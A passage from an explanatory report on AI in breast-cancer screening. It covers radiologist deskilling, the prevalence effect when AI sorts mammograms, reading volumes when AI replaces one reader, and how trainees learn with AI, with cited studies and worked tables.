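MASAI compared AI-supported screening with unaided double reading by radiologists who also used AI at other times. Their unaided reading may differ from that of radiologists who never had AI. If it had declined, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, which would have widened the gap between the groups and made AI look better than it was. There is no evidence of such a decline, but the published totals are not enough to rule it out.

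A different problem with PRAIM's control group is that some radiologists switched to their usual software because the AI had not tagged an examination "normal". They then read the examination without the AI's marks, but already knew that the AI had not cleared it.

The Danish and American studies include unaided readings from before AI was introduced. Neither programme later switched the AI off to test how well its radiologists read without it. In Stockholm, the radiologists did all their readings without seeing the AI's result, so they could not come to depend on it.

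Better detection with AI can't replace such a test, because the AI can make up for skill that radiologists lose. Suppose a programme has 100 cancers and the AI marks 90 of them. The radiologist accepts 80 of those 90 and finds 5 of the other 10 herself, for a total of 85. After some years her own search gets worse and she finds only 2 of the 10, but she still accepts 80 of the marked ones, so the total is 82. If the AI then failed, she might find 60 cancers instead of the 75 she would once have found without it.

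A programme would have trouble noticing even the drop from 85 to 82. In MASAI, which had 53,000 women in its AI group, the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 76.4% to 84.2%, too wide to reveal a three-point decline. A better version of the software could also offset the decline entirely.

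## How does it affect detection when AI chooses which mammograms people read?

When AI sorts mammograms by risk, cancer becomes rarer in some of the lists that people read and more common in others, which probably changes how they read. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, so readers may miss more cancers in a list that the AI rates low-risk and raise more false alarms in one it rates high-risk. Researchers have seen this pattern in laboratory experiments and in one American hospital, but apparently nobody has tested it in a programme that uses AI to sort mammograms.

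### Why people miss rare targets

In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, see-through objects. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022). Researchers have replicated this result many times and call it the prevalence effect.

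Part of the effect occurs because people get used to pressing the "nothing there" key and press it by mistake. Letting them correct these mistakes reduces the effect but does not remove it. Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, describes two further causes. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner, and in eye-tracking experiments they more often quit without having looked at the target. They also need more evidence before reporting a target (a stricter criterion).

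When nearly every image is normal, a searcher who gives up early and doubts faint signs will usually be right and will raise fewer false alarms. But cancer screening is meant to find the rare cases.

### The same 50 cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect occurs in radiologists' ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the screening lists of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. The cases had invented names and dates of birth, and radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to report it as abnormal. This raised the share of examinations with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

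Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers even though the images came with CAD marks. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

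These rates suggest that both the criterion and discrimination changed. From the clinic to the laboratory, the criterion fell from 0.16 to −0.28, and discrimination (d-prime) rose from about 1.4 to 1.8. If only the criterion had changed, readers who flagged 27% of the normal mammograms would have found about 77% of the cancers instead of 88%.

One reason may be that the laboratory readers searched more thoroughly. Three hours for 100 cases is nearly two minutes each, more time than routine screening usually allows. They may have searched more thoroughly because they expected many cancers, or because they were taking part in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the difference, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

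The clinic figure is also based on only 50 readings, because each case went to a single radiologist. Allowing only for chance, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The six radiologists who were in both halves showed the same pattern, but in the clinic they had read only 41% of the test cases.

The researchers could not make the two conditions differ only in prevalence. If half of the mammograms in a screening clinic showed cancer, the radiologists would notice at once. In a laboratory study with 1% prevalence, radiologists would have to read thousands of normal mammograms.

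### An experiment that found no change

In 2003, David Gur and colleagues reported that prevalence did not significantly affect how well observers read images for abnormalities such as nodules and rib fractures. But they measured performance with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which stays the same when readers only become more reluctant to flag, even if they miss more cancers. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found changes in the readers' confidence ratings that were consistent with this reluctance, according to Evans and colleagues.

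The experiment may also not have tested cancer prevalence as low as in real screening. The plan in its research grant, listed on Grantome, was for prevalence levels from about 33% down to about 2%. Even 2% is more than three times the rate in a programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women.

### CAD when cancers are rare

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) taught volunteers without medical training to recognise a cancer pasted into normal mammograms. In one experiment, 24 people searched without CAD. In another, 24 searched with red boxes that usually surrounded the cancer.

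| Share of cancers missed | Half of images with cancer | 2% of images with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No CAD in the experiment | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| CAD marked the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| CAD marked only a wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| CAD marked nothing | 1.7% | 25.8% |

The volunteers found nearly all the cancers when cancers were common, regardless of CAD. When cancers were rare, the volunteers missed a quarter of those that CAD had not marked, compared with a tenth in the experiment without CAD. Laboratory studies with many cancers may therefore underestimate how often readers overlook unmarked cancers in real screening.

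The task was far easier than a radiologist's, because the volunteers were looking for one particular cancer. When Kunar and colleagues used eight different masses, four cancerous and four benign, people without CAD still missed more cancers at low prevalence (20.0%) than at high prevalence (8.5%). When CAD was added to this harder task and marked the wrong place, people missed about 24% of the cancers whether masses were common or rare. They also raised false alarms on 27% to 47% of normal images, so the task may have been too difficult for prevalence to matter much.

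Searching an image before seeing the computer's marks may help people find cancers when cancers are rare. In Kunar's 2022 experiments, a tenth of the images contained a cancer. Volunteers missed fewer cancers when they always searched first and then saw the marks than when the marks were there from the start, and they didn't raise more false alarms. But when volunteers could choose whether to look at the marks, they did so for only 34% of images and missed more cancers overall.

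### One list becomes two

AI triage makes cancer more common in one list and rarer in the other. Suppose 100,000 examinations contain 600 cancers, and the AI sets aside the least suspicious half, which contains 30 of them. The other half then contains 570.

| | Examinations | Cancers | Prevalence | One cancer in every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sorting | 100,000 | 600 | 0.60% | 167 |
| High-risk list | 50,000 | 570 | 1.14% | 88 |
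| Low-risk list | 50,000 | 30 | 0.06% | 1,667 |

Prevalence in the high-risk list has not quite doubled, and at 1.14% it is still so low that a radiologist might not notice the increase. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes an editorial in which Wolfe points out that removing half of the examinations in North American screening would raise prevalence only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Evans's team likewise thought that their own test cases, which tripled prevalence to about 1%, were unlikely to affect how radiologists read.

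Wolfe's point depends on the AI's threshold for selecting examinations. If the AI selected only the 10,000 most suspicious examinations and these contained 500 of the 600 cancers, prevalence among them would be 5%, more than eight times the original rate. Such a narrow selection is realistic, since in the Swedish MASAI trial a second reader saw only the 7.2% of examinations with the top score.

In the example, cancer prevalence changes more in the low-risk list, where cancers become ten times rarer. A radiologist who read 5,000 of these examinations a year would see about three cancers.

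### What an ideal reader would do

Signal detection theory gives the amount by which a reader should adjust. If the costs of a missed cancer and a false alarm stay the same, the best criterion moves by

change in c = ln(old odds of cancer ÷ new odds of cancer) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm and the odds are the number of cancers divided by the number of normal examinations. Take again a reader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity (d-prime 2.12, criterion 0.22). In the high-risk list the odds are 1.91 times as high as before, so the criterion falls by 0.30. In the low-risk list they are about a tenth of what they were, so it rises by 1.09.

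| | Cancers found, criterion unchanged | Cancers found, criterion adjusted | False alarms, criterion unchanged | False alarms, criterion adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk list | 456 of 570 | 498 of 570 | 4,943 | about 8,100 |
| Low-risk list | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 4,997 | about 450 |
| Both lists | 480 of 600 | 510 of 600 | 9,940 | about 8,600 |

The adjusting reader finds 30 more cancers overall and raises about 1,400 fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity on the low-risk list drops from 80% to 40%. A prevalence effect can therefore improve a programme's overall results even though readers miss more cancers among the women the AI rated low-risk.

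The gain from real lists would be smaller than calculated. The calculation assumes that both lists are as easy to read as the original, but an AI puts normal mammograms that look suspicious into the high-risk list and cancers that look harmless into the low-risk one. It also assumes that readers know the prevalence and adjust to it fully, but nobody knows how fully radiologists adjust.

The reader's skill is the same in both lists, though sensitivity would be 87% in one and 40% in the other.

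### The list labelled low-risk

Readers may respond to what they believe about a list of images as well as to how many cancers they find in it. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* draws on two studies by Reed and colleagues, in which 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays. Fifteen of the X-rays were abnormal, but the researchers told the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22. Radiologists who expected the fewest spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image, and those who expected the most spent 17 to 18 seconds. The images were equally difficult in each case, so expectation alone seems to have nearly doubled the reading time.

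Spending less time did not clearly make readers less accurate. Health Imaging's *Radiology*, which describes an experiment of this design, reports no significant difference in AUC. But the lowest rate of abnormal examinations that readers expected was 30%, so the experiment is weak evidence about a list in which one examination in 1,667 has a cancer. AUC also would not detect a change only in readers' threshold for calling an examination abnormal.

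In a triage programme, a low-risk label leads readers to expect to find almost nothing, which may be one reason radiologists in the German PRAIM study read examinations tagged "normal" so quickly.

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested the nearest laboratory equivalent of a low-risk label. University students looked for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. When the computer flagged an image, the message "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely" appeared beside it. For some participants, unflagged images carried the message "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", and for the rest, unflagged images carried no message. The computer failed to flag 10 of the 30 cancers.

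Participants missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider. They raised no fewer false alarms. An explicit all-clear seems to reassure people more than no message does, so programmes have reason to be careful about printing "low risk" on an examination that someone still has to read.

The experiment had no group without computer messages, and its 10% prevalence was much higher than in screening. Students earning course credit also have less reason than radiologists to keep searching.

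### A Swedish list in which half the women had cancer

The closest test with radiologists is *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). It used mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women screened at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm between 2010 and 2013. The original recall decisions came from ordinary double reading, in which cancer was rare. Three other breast radiologists then read the mixed set, again with two readers per examination and a consensus discussion, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. Nobody told them how many cancers to expect.

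| After consensus | Original screening | Half-cancer list, no AI | Half-cancer list, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled, of 379 | 232 | 307 | 284 |
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 6 | 124 | 53 |
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |
| d′ | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original readers but recalled about 20 times as many healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and unintentionally became more willing to flag mammograms.

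A change in criterion cannot be the whole explanation. If only the criterion had changed, readers who found 81% of the cancers would have had a specificity of about 94%, with some 23 false alarms instead of 124. Part of the fall in d-prime may come from the formula, which assumes that suspicion varies as much among cancers as among normal examinations. If it varies more among cancers, the formula gives a lower d-prime for a reader with a lower criterion, even when skill is the same. For this to explain the whole fall, the bell curve for cancers would have to be nearly three times as wide as the one for normal examinations.

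The study radiologists also saw only the current images, while the original readers could compare earlier mammograms and see a woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported. Without earlier images, a reader can't tell that an odd-looking patch has been there unchanged for years, so more healthy women's mammograms look suspicious.

They were also different people, working in a laboratory where a false alarm harmed nobody. The setting alone may affect performance. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine radiologists reread in the laboratory mammograms they had already read in the clinic, and on average they performed significantly better in the clinic. Evans's radiologists did better in the laboratory, so the effect of the setting is not always the same.

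### When AI pulls the other way

In the Stockholm study, the AI partly reversed the shift. Its score ran from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 40 or more as positive. An earlier study had set that threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. On this list, the AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy women. When readers saw its scores, their decisions became more like the AI's. They found 16 cancers that they had missed without the scores, but missed 39 that they had found without them, and they recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

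Some of that change was automation bias, because readers dropped correct suspicions when the AI disagreed. They did this mostly on examinations they had rated only mildly suspicious. But d-prime rose, so the AI's advice also helped them separate cancers from normal examinations.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this general pull towards the AI's threshold from errors caused by wrong advice. They think programmes could use the pull deliberately, to find more cancers in high-risk groups and avoid false alarms in low-risk ones. By the same reasoning, they expect readers of a low-risk list to have lower sensitivity and higher specificity, though their study did not include such a list.

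### Keeping readers alert

Laboratory remedies for the prevalence effect have mostly failed, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A short burst of practice with feedback on images full of targets, before people moved on to images with few, did seem to help. Most of that work used baggage X-rays, and the researchers had not tried this practice in radiology.

Adding fake cancers to a list is another way to make cancer seem more common, and the fakes could also be used to monitor readers. In a simulated screening task in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding fake targets led people to find more real ones, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled and people got no better at telling targets from non-targets.

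A programme could also leave the low-risk list to the AI, as in the Córdoba study. In the example of 100,000 examinations, people would read 50,000 low-risk mammograms to find 24 cancers if their criterion stayed the same (one per 2,100 readings), or about 12 if they adjusted it fully (one per 4,200). Leaving the list to the AI would save those readings but miss those cancers, so a programme needs to know how many cancers people find on that list.

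No published trial seems to have isolated the effect of sorting. In MASAI, examinations in the top group had a high score, computer marks and a second reader, and any of these could have helped radiologists find a cancer. To separate the effect of prevalence, researchers would have to give radiologists the same examinations in either a mixed list or sorted lists, hide the AI's scores, and wait for interval cancers. Another group who saw the "low-risk" label would show how much the label itself matters. The trial would have to be very large because the low-risk list contains so few cancers.

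## How many mammograms will each radiologist read if AI replaces one of two readers?

Each radiologist will read about half as many mammograms as now, unless programmes give the remaining work to fewer people. In Norway, the average would fall from about 5,200 readings a year to 2,600, below the 5,000 that several European programmes recommend. Studies of reading volume suggest that accuracy would fall only slightly, mostly through more false alarms. But these studies compare high-volume radiologists with low-volume ones rather than following the same radiologists as their workload shrinks. Which readings the AI takes over, and from whom, may matter more than the drop in volume.

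### Sharing out Norway's mammograms

Hovda and colleagues report that 95 radiologists read 247,122 screening examinations at Norway's 16 breast centres in 2024. With two readings per examination, that makes 494,244 readings, or about 5,200 per radiologist. If AI did one of the two, each radiologist would do about 2,600. Each remaining reading would still be unaided practice, provided the radiologist doesn't see the AI's result while reading, as in the Stockholm trial.

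The programme could instead keep each remaining reader at 5,000 examinations a year. It would then need only about 49 readers, and the other 46 would stop reading screening mammograms. If each centre reads only its own examinations, fewer than 49 readers could reach 5,000, because few centres have a number of examinations that is a multiple of 5,000. The table shows how many readers a centre could keep at 5,000 or more.

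| | Examinations in 2024 | Readers at 5,000 a year, two radiologists per examination | Readers at 5,000 a year, one radiologist and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest centre | 5,635 | 2 | 1 |
| Second smallest | 8,557 | 3 | 1 |
| Third smallest | 8,773 | 3 | 1 |
| Largest centre | 24,857 | 9 | 4 |
| All 16 centres | 247,122 | 93 | 42 |

The three smallest centres would each have a single screen reader. Nobody there could cover when that person was ill or on holiday, and a Norwegian consensus meeting takes at least two radiologists. A small centre could let two people share the work and accept that each reads fewer than 5,000 mammograms. It could also read some of a larger centre's mammograms, since digital images are easy to send. Radiologists who stopped screen-reading would still see mammograms when they examined recalled women and patients with symptoms.

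### Six working days a year

The time saved is small. Hovda's team allowed a full minute per reading, more than the measured average, and found that screen-reading took only 6.5 years of full-time work across the country, or 9% of the radiologists' total. With AI as one reader, it would take 3.3 years, or 4.5%. The average radiologist would spend about 6 working days a year on screen-reading instead of 12.

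The time saved would differ between centres. One centre with two radiologist positions and nearly 16,000 examinations spends 21% of its radiologists' time on screen-reading and would save about a tenth of their total time. Another has ten positions, spends 5% of their time on screen-reading, and would save very little.

Recalled women take up much more of a radiologist's time, about an hour for each assessment. By Hovda's figures, each percentage-point rise in the recall rate adds nearly two years of full-time work. If recall rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%, the extra assessments would use up all the time the AI had saved. In the Swedish MASAI trial, where AI cut human readings by 44%, recall rose by only 0.2 points. But a rise of 0.7 points, as in Córdoba, would cancel about 40% of Norway's saving. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI may be finding more cancers.

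### Minimums and the evidence for them

Countries differ widely on how many mammograms a radiologist should read. The United States requires 960 every two years, Australia requires 2,000 a year, and many European programmes require 5,000 a year. A panel advising the European Commission suggested between 3,500 and 11,000, according to *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences*. A Norwegian radiologist reading 2,600 a year would meet the American and Australian requirements but not the European ones.

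The figure of 5,000, like the minimums for reading ECGs, came from expert opinion. Solveig Roth Hoff of Ålesund Hospital and her colleagues tested it in 2019 with Norwegian screening data from 2006 to 2016. The study covered 2,373,433 readings by 121 radiologists, according to RSNA's *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography*. The table shows the results AuntMinnieEurope published and the d-prime values calculated from them.

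| Readings a year | Sensitivity | False alarms before consensus | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 5.3% | 2.7 |
| 4,000 | 89% | 4.0% | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 3.6% | 3.1 |

Hoff's team judged 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year to be the best range. Above that range, cancer detection fell from 4.7 per 1,000 at 10,000 readings to 3.9 at 18,000. Hoff suspects fatigue is the cause, though few radiologists read that many.

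Performance differs little across the range of reading volumes that matters for Norway. If it changes evenly between the volumes in the table, a radiologist who reads 2,600 mammograms a year finds about one fewer cancer in every 100 than one who reads 5,200, and raises five or six more false alarms per 1,000 women. A consensus meeting would dismiss many of these false alarms.

Data from England show a similar pattern. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) covers 759 readers and 6.1 million women. Readers who read 2,000 mammograms a year wanted to recall 5.8% of women, those who read 5,000 wanted to recall 5.3%, and those who read 10,000 wanted to recall 4.5%. All three groups found 7.6 or 7.7 cancers per 1,000. The study had no data on interval cancers, so these figures leave out cancers that both readers missed.

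Earlier research was mixed on whether radiologists who read more mammograms perform better. Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*, list eight studies in which sensitivity had no link to reading volume, five in which it rose with volume, and one in which the relationship was curved. For specificity, five studies found no link, five found a rise, one found a curve and one found a fall. Many of these studies had few readers.

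Gandomkar's own data come from 905 doctors, most of them screening readers in Australia and New Zealand, who each judged at least one test set of 60 cases. Those who read 101 to 150 mammograms a week had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.85 for those who read 51 to 100. Halving Norwegian volumes would move the average radiologist roughly from the first group to the second. The clear drop was among those who read fewer than 20 a week, or about 1,000 a year, whose average AUC was 0.78. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* cites another study in which years of experience did not make up for reading fewer than 1,000 a year.

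An average of 2,600 is well above that level, but Hoff's radiologists read between 153 and 19,500 mammograms a year. If AI halved each radiologist's volume, those who now read fewer than 2,000 would read fewer than 1,000. A programme could avoid this by taking the least active readers off the rota first.

### Do good readers read more, or does reading more make them good?

As with ECGs, a link between volume and accuracy doesn't prove that practice causes accuracy. Suppose a department has two radiologists whose accuracy doesn't change with practice. One raises false alarms on 3% of healthy women and the other on 6%. The head of department notices and gives the better one 8,000 mammograms a year and the other 2,000. A study of this department would find that the high-volume reader is more accurate, but neither radiologist would get worse if AI halved both workloads.

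The English researchers raise this possibility. They also note that people who read more mammograms have longer reading sessions, and that specificity tends to improve during a session. If longer sessions explain the benefit, a radiologist could keep it at 2,600 mammograms a year by reading them in fewer, longer sittings. Hoff's team had no data on the radiologists' age or training, and the English team had none on their years of experience, so these factors could explain part of the pattern.

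A radiologist who has already done 50,000 readings may lose little skill by reading fewer mammograms each year. In Hoff's study, the rate of false alarms before consensus fell from 6.7% among radiologists who had done 500 readings in the programme to 3.6% among those who had done 20,000, while sensitivity stayed at 89%. A new reader would reach 20,000 readings in about four years at 5,200 a year, but would need nearly eight years at 2,600.

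To separate the effect of practice from selection, researchers would have to follow the same radiologists as their volume changed for reasons unrelated to their ability. A programme that replaces one reader with AI at some centres before others would create such a change. Apparently no published study has used one.

### Which reader the AI replaces

The two readers in double reading often differ in skill. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 249,402 screens from the Region of Southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018. Radiologists with less than five years' experience did 56.5% of the first readings, while those with ten years or more did 68.0% of the second readings. Second readers had a higher sensitivity, 67.8% against 63.5%, and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

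*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) used the same records to simulate replacing one of the two readers with a commercial AI. Sensitivity did not change measurably when the AI replaced the first reader, but it fell by 1.58 percentage points, or about 32 of the 2,033 cancers, when the AI replaced the second. Human readings fell by about 49% in both cases.

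In a third version, which did best, the AI cleared the least suspicious examinations, recalled the most suspicious ones, and left the middle half to two radiologists. Sensitivity rose by 1.33 percentage points, but the AI would have read half of the mammograms without a radiologist, which Danish guidelines did not allow.

The simulation couldn't account for how the AI might influence radiologists, because none of them had seen its results. When the AI disagreed with the remaining reader on a case that had not actually gone to arbitration, the researchers assumed an arbitrator would have been as accurate as usual.

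The result favours replacing the first reader, but that would take readings from the radiologists who need them most. All 23 radiologists in the Danish data did first readings, but only 14 also did second readings. If they all worked throughout the four years, they averaged about 5,400 readings a year each. If AI replaced the first reader and the same 14 did all the second readings, they would average about 4,450 a year and the other nine would do none. If AI replaced the second reader, all 23 would average about 2,700. Kühl and colleagues ask how radiologists would become good enough to sustain double reading without the experience they get from first reading.

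### More arbitration in Britain

Most simulations rely on assumptions about what arbitrators would do with the AI's opinion, but Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used real arbitrators in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Using the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, they kept the original first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of Google's AI. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it, both for the original two readers and for the first reader paired with AI.

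After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% when AI replaced one reader and 48.0% with two human readers, while specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. Both results met the researchers' test for being no worse than two human readers. Sensitivity is low because follow-up lasted 39 months. Human readings fell by 46% instead of 50% because the AI could not process 8.7% of examinations, such as those of women with breast implants.

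The AI also created more work for arbitrators. At one centre, which arbitrates only disagreements, the share of examinations sent to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. At the other, which arbitrates every examination that anyone flags, it rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, Warren's team estimated that total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Applying the same assumption to their published counts gives a reduction of only about a third at each centre, so their estimates may include some other adjustment. Another simulation, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, estimated a 30% to 45% saving in human work.

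Norway's consensus meetings discuss every flagged examination, as the second London centre does. If the meetings grew by 22%, as at that centre, the extra meeting time would take up about a fifth of the time AI saved. If they grew by 142%, as at the first centre, it would take up all of it.

Arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage. Before arbitration, the reader and AI together had flagged about a third of the cancers that surfaced later, as interval cancers or at the next screen, compared with 13–15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the shares were 8–9% with AI and about 6% without it. The arbitrators rejected the AI's recommendation to recall 93 women who had cancer. They had some reason to distrust it, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's position. They also correctly rejected its recommendation to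 recall 2,307 healthy women.

### Cancers seen and lessons learned

A count of readings treats all mammograms as equally instructive, although more than 99 in 100 show no cancer. An American radiologist who reads the minimum of 480 a year would see two or three cancers. In *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, their editorial on Hoff's study, Rosenberg and Seidenwurm (2019) argue that radiologists should also have to detect a minimum number of cancers, and that test sets with a high proportion of cancers should count towards that number.

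By that measure, how a programme uses AI matters more than how many readings it saves. Suppose 40 radiologists share the 100,000 examinations in the earlier triage example. Of the 600 cancers, 500 are among the 10,000 examinations the AI rates most suspicious, and only 30 are in the half it rates least suspicious.

| | Readings per radiologist | Cancers each radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 5,000 | 30 |
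| AI replaces one of the two | 2,500 | 15 |
| One radiologist reads everything, a second reads the 10,000 most suspicious | 2,750 | about 28 |
| AI clears the least suspicious half, two radiologists read the rest | 2,500 | about 29 |

The last three arrangements save about the same number of readings, but a radiologist sees half as many cancers only when AI replaces a reader outright. With triage, as in MASAI, radiologists see nearly as many cancers as before.

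That doesn't settle which arrangement is better for skill. The most consistent finding in the volume studies is that people who read more mammograms raise fewer false alarms, and they may learn to do so from normal mammograms. Kühl and colleagues warn that sending readers fewer normal images could weaken their ability to tell normal from abnormal. Radiologists in a triage programme may also see the AI's score beside each cancer, which would give them less practice at finding cancers unaided. No study has compared readers who saw equal numbers of mammograms but different numbers of cancers.

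Readers also have to find out whether they were right. According to *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, Australia's screening programme sends its radiologists all biopsy results every month and a personal report every three months on the cancers they found and missed. The radiologists interviewed valued this feedback highly.

Diagnostic work, which means examining patients with symptoms or suspicious findings, may also teach radiologists whether the findings they suspect turn out to be cancer. Contemporary OB/GYN's *More screening lowers false positive mammography rate* describes an American study in which radiologists who concentrated on screening found fewer cancers than those who did more diagnostic work. The researchers suggested a minimum for diagnostic reading as well, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

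Double reading itself gives radiologists feedback, because a colleague sometimes catches a cancer that the first reader missed. In the English data, this happened 0.5 to 1 times per 1,000 examinations, so a radiologist who does 2,500 first readings a year would learn of about two such misses. Hoff told RSNA that less experienced radiologists learn from their seniors in consensus meetings. If AI replaces the colleague, the reader can still learn from cancers that only the AI flagged, provided the programme tells the reader about them.

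Warren's team suggests telling readers how the AI's predictions turned out. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. In 80 of these women the cancer surfaced only afterwards, in some cases three years later at the next screen. By then the arbitrators will have forgotten the case, so the programme would have to show them the old images.

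## How do trainees learn to read images when AI reads them first?

Trainees read images better with AI, but nobody knows yet how years of training with it will affect their reading without it. In experiments in several fields, beginners trained with AI and then tested without it did about as well as conventionally trained beginners, or somewhat better. These experiments were short, and apparently none used mammograms.

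### Judging first and finding out afterwards

People learn to read images by judging many of them and finding out which judgements were wrong. *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* reports that BreastScreen Australia requires new radiologists to do 2,000 practice readings, called shadow reads, before they report on their own. American cardiology societies recommended a minimum of 500 supervised ECGs. At six cancers per 1,000 women, 2,000 mammograms contain only about 12 cancers, so trainees also need practice sets with many more cancers.

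The best sets of practice cases have trainees give their own answer before they see the correct one. *Structured evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive tool* (Pietrosanu, Gay and colleagues, 2012) describes Lesion Zoo, a collection of breast lesions for trainee radiologists. Trainees describe a lesion, rate their confidence, and then see how an expert panel described it. Radiologists in Vietnam found significantly more cancers after working through a training set with immediate feedback (*Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*).

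Feedback may not be essential for every kind of learning. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, mammogram readers who were new to MRI had one day of training and then read a set of scans. They improved as they read, although nobody told them which answers were right.

An AI result on the screen can prevent a mistake that the trainee would have learned from. Suppose a trainee reading alone would find 7 of the 12 cancers in her shadow reads and later learn that she had missed 5. If an AI marks 10 of the 12 and she accepts every mark, she may miss only 2, but she won't know that she would have missed 3 of the marked cancers on her own.

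The opposing argument, made by He, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Tool and Trainer?*, is that practice teaches beginners little if they can't tell which features matter, and that an AI's marks can show them. Their review of other fields includes examples of AI both hindering and helping learning. Students who had used a chatbot that gave complete solutions to mathematics problems did worse once they lost access to it, whereas professional Go players made better decisions in tournaments after studying an AI's moves. He and colleagues think the difference depends partly on whether learners still have to work out the answer themselves.

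### Better scores with the AI on

Most studies of trainees and AI measure how much the AI helps while trainees are using it. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, tested 17 radiologists in Singapore on 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists read all the cases without AI over six weeks, then read them again with AI after a month's break.

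| | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| Four senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Four consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | 96.0% | 97.0% |

With AI, both junior and senior residents found significantly more cancers, while the consultants' gain could be due to chance. Goh and colleagues conclude that AI significantly improved the residents' performance, but neither group's gain in AUC, their main measure, was significant (p = 0.38 for juniors and 0.13 for seniors).

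The paper also suggests that AI could support training, but its experiment did not test this. A typical junior resident found about 142 of the 250 cancers alone and 154 with AI. The study did not include a third reading with the AI off, which could have shown whether residents then found more cancers than they first had alone because the AI's marks had taught them something, fewer because they had begun to wait for the marks, or about the same number.

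Trainees did better with AI in other studies too. In *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training*, four residents found 58% of fractures without AI and 77% with it. The most experienced resident, two years into training, hardly improved. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes a study of brain MRI in which trainees reached the correct diagnosis in 30% of cases without AI and 55% with it, while specialists did not benefit.

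In a smaller mammography study from Malaysia, *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* (2025), Ramli Hamid, Ab Mumin and colleagues say in the abstract that AI significantly improved every group of readers, but their table shows no significant change in any overall measure. One of the two trainees improved with AI, from an AUC of 0.741 to 0.814. The other, who had the highest unaided AUC of the four readers (0.811), dropped slightly to 0.799.

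Residents readily use AI when it is available. In Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues' *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), eight Italian residents scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. When they could choose, they asked for the AI's scores in 70% of cases. Their errors fell with AI, which the paper calls upskilling, but this was again measured while they had the AI's help. Beginners have less experience to check a wrong suggestion against, and in Dratsch's mammography experiment the inexperienced readers followed wrong ratings most often.

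### Trained with AI, tested without it

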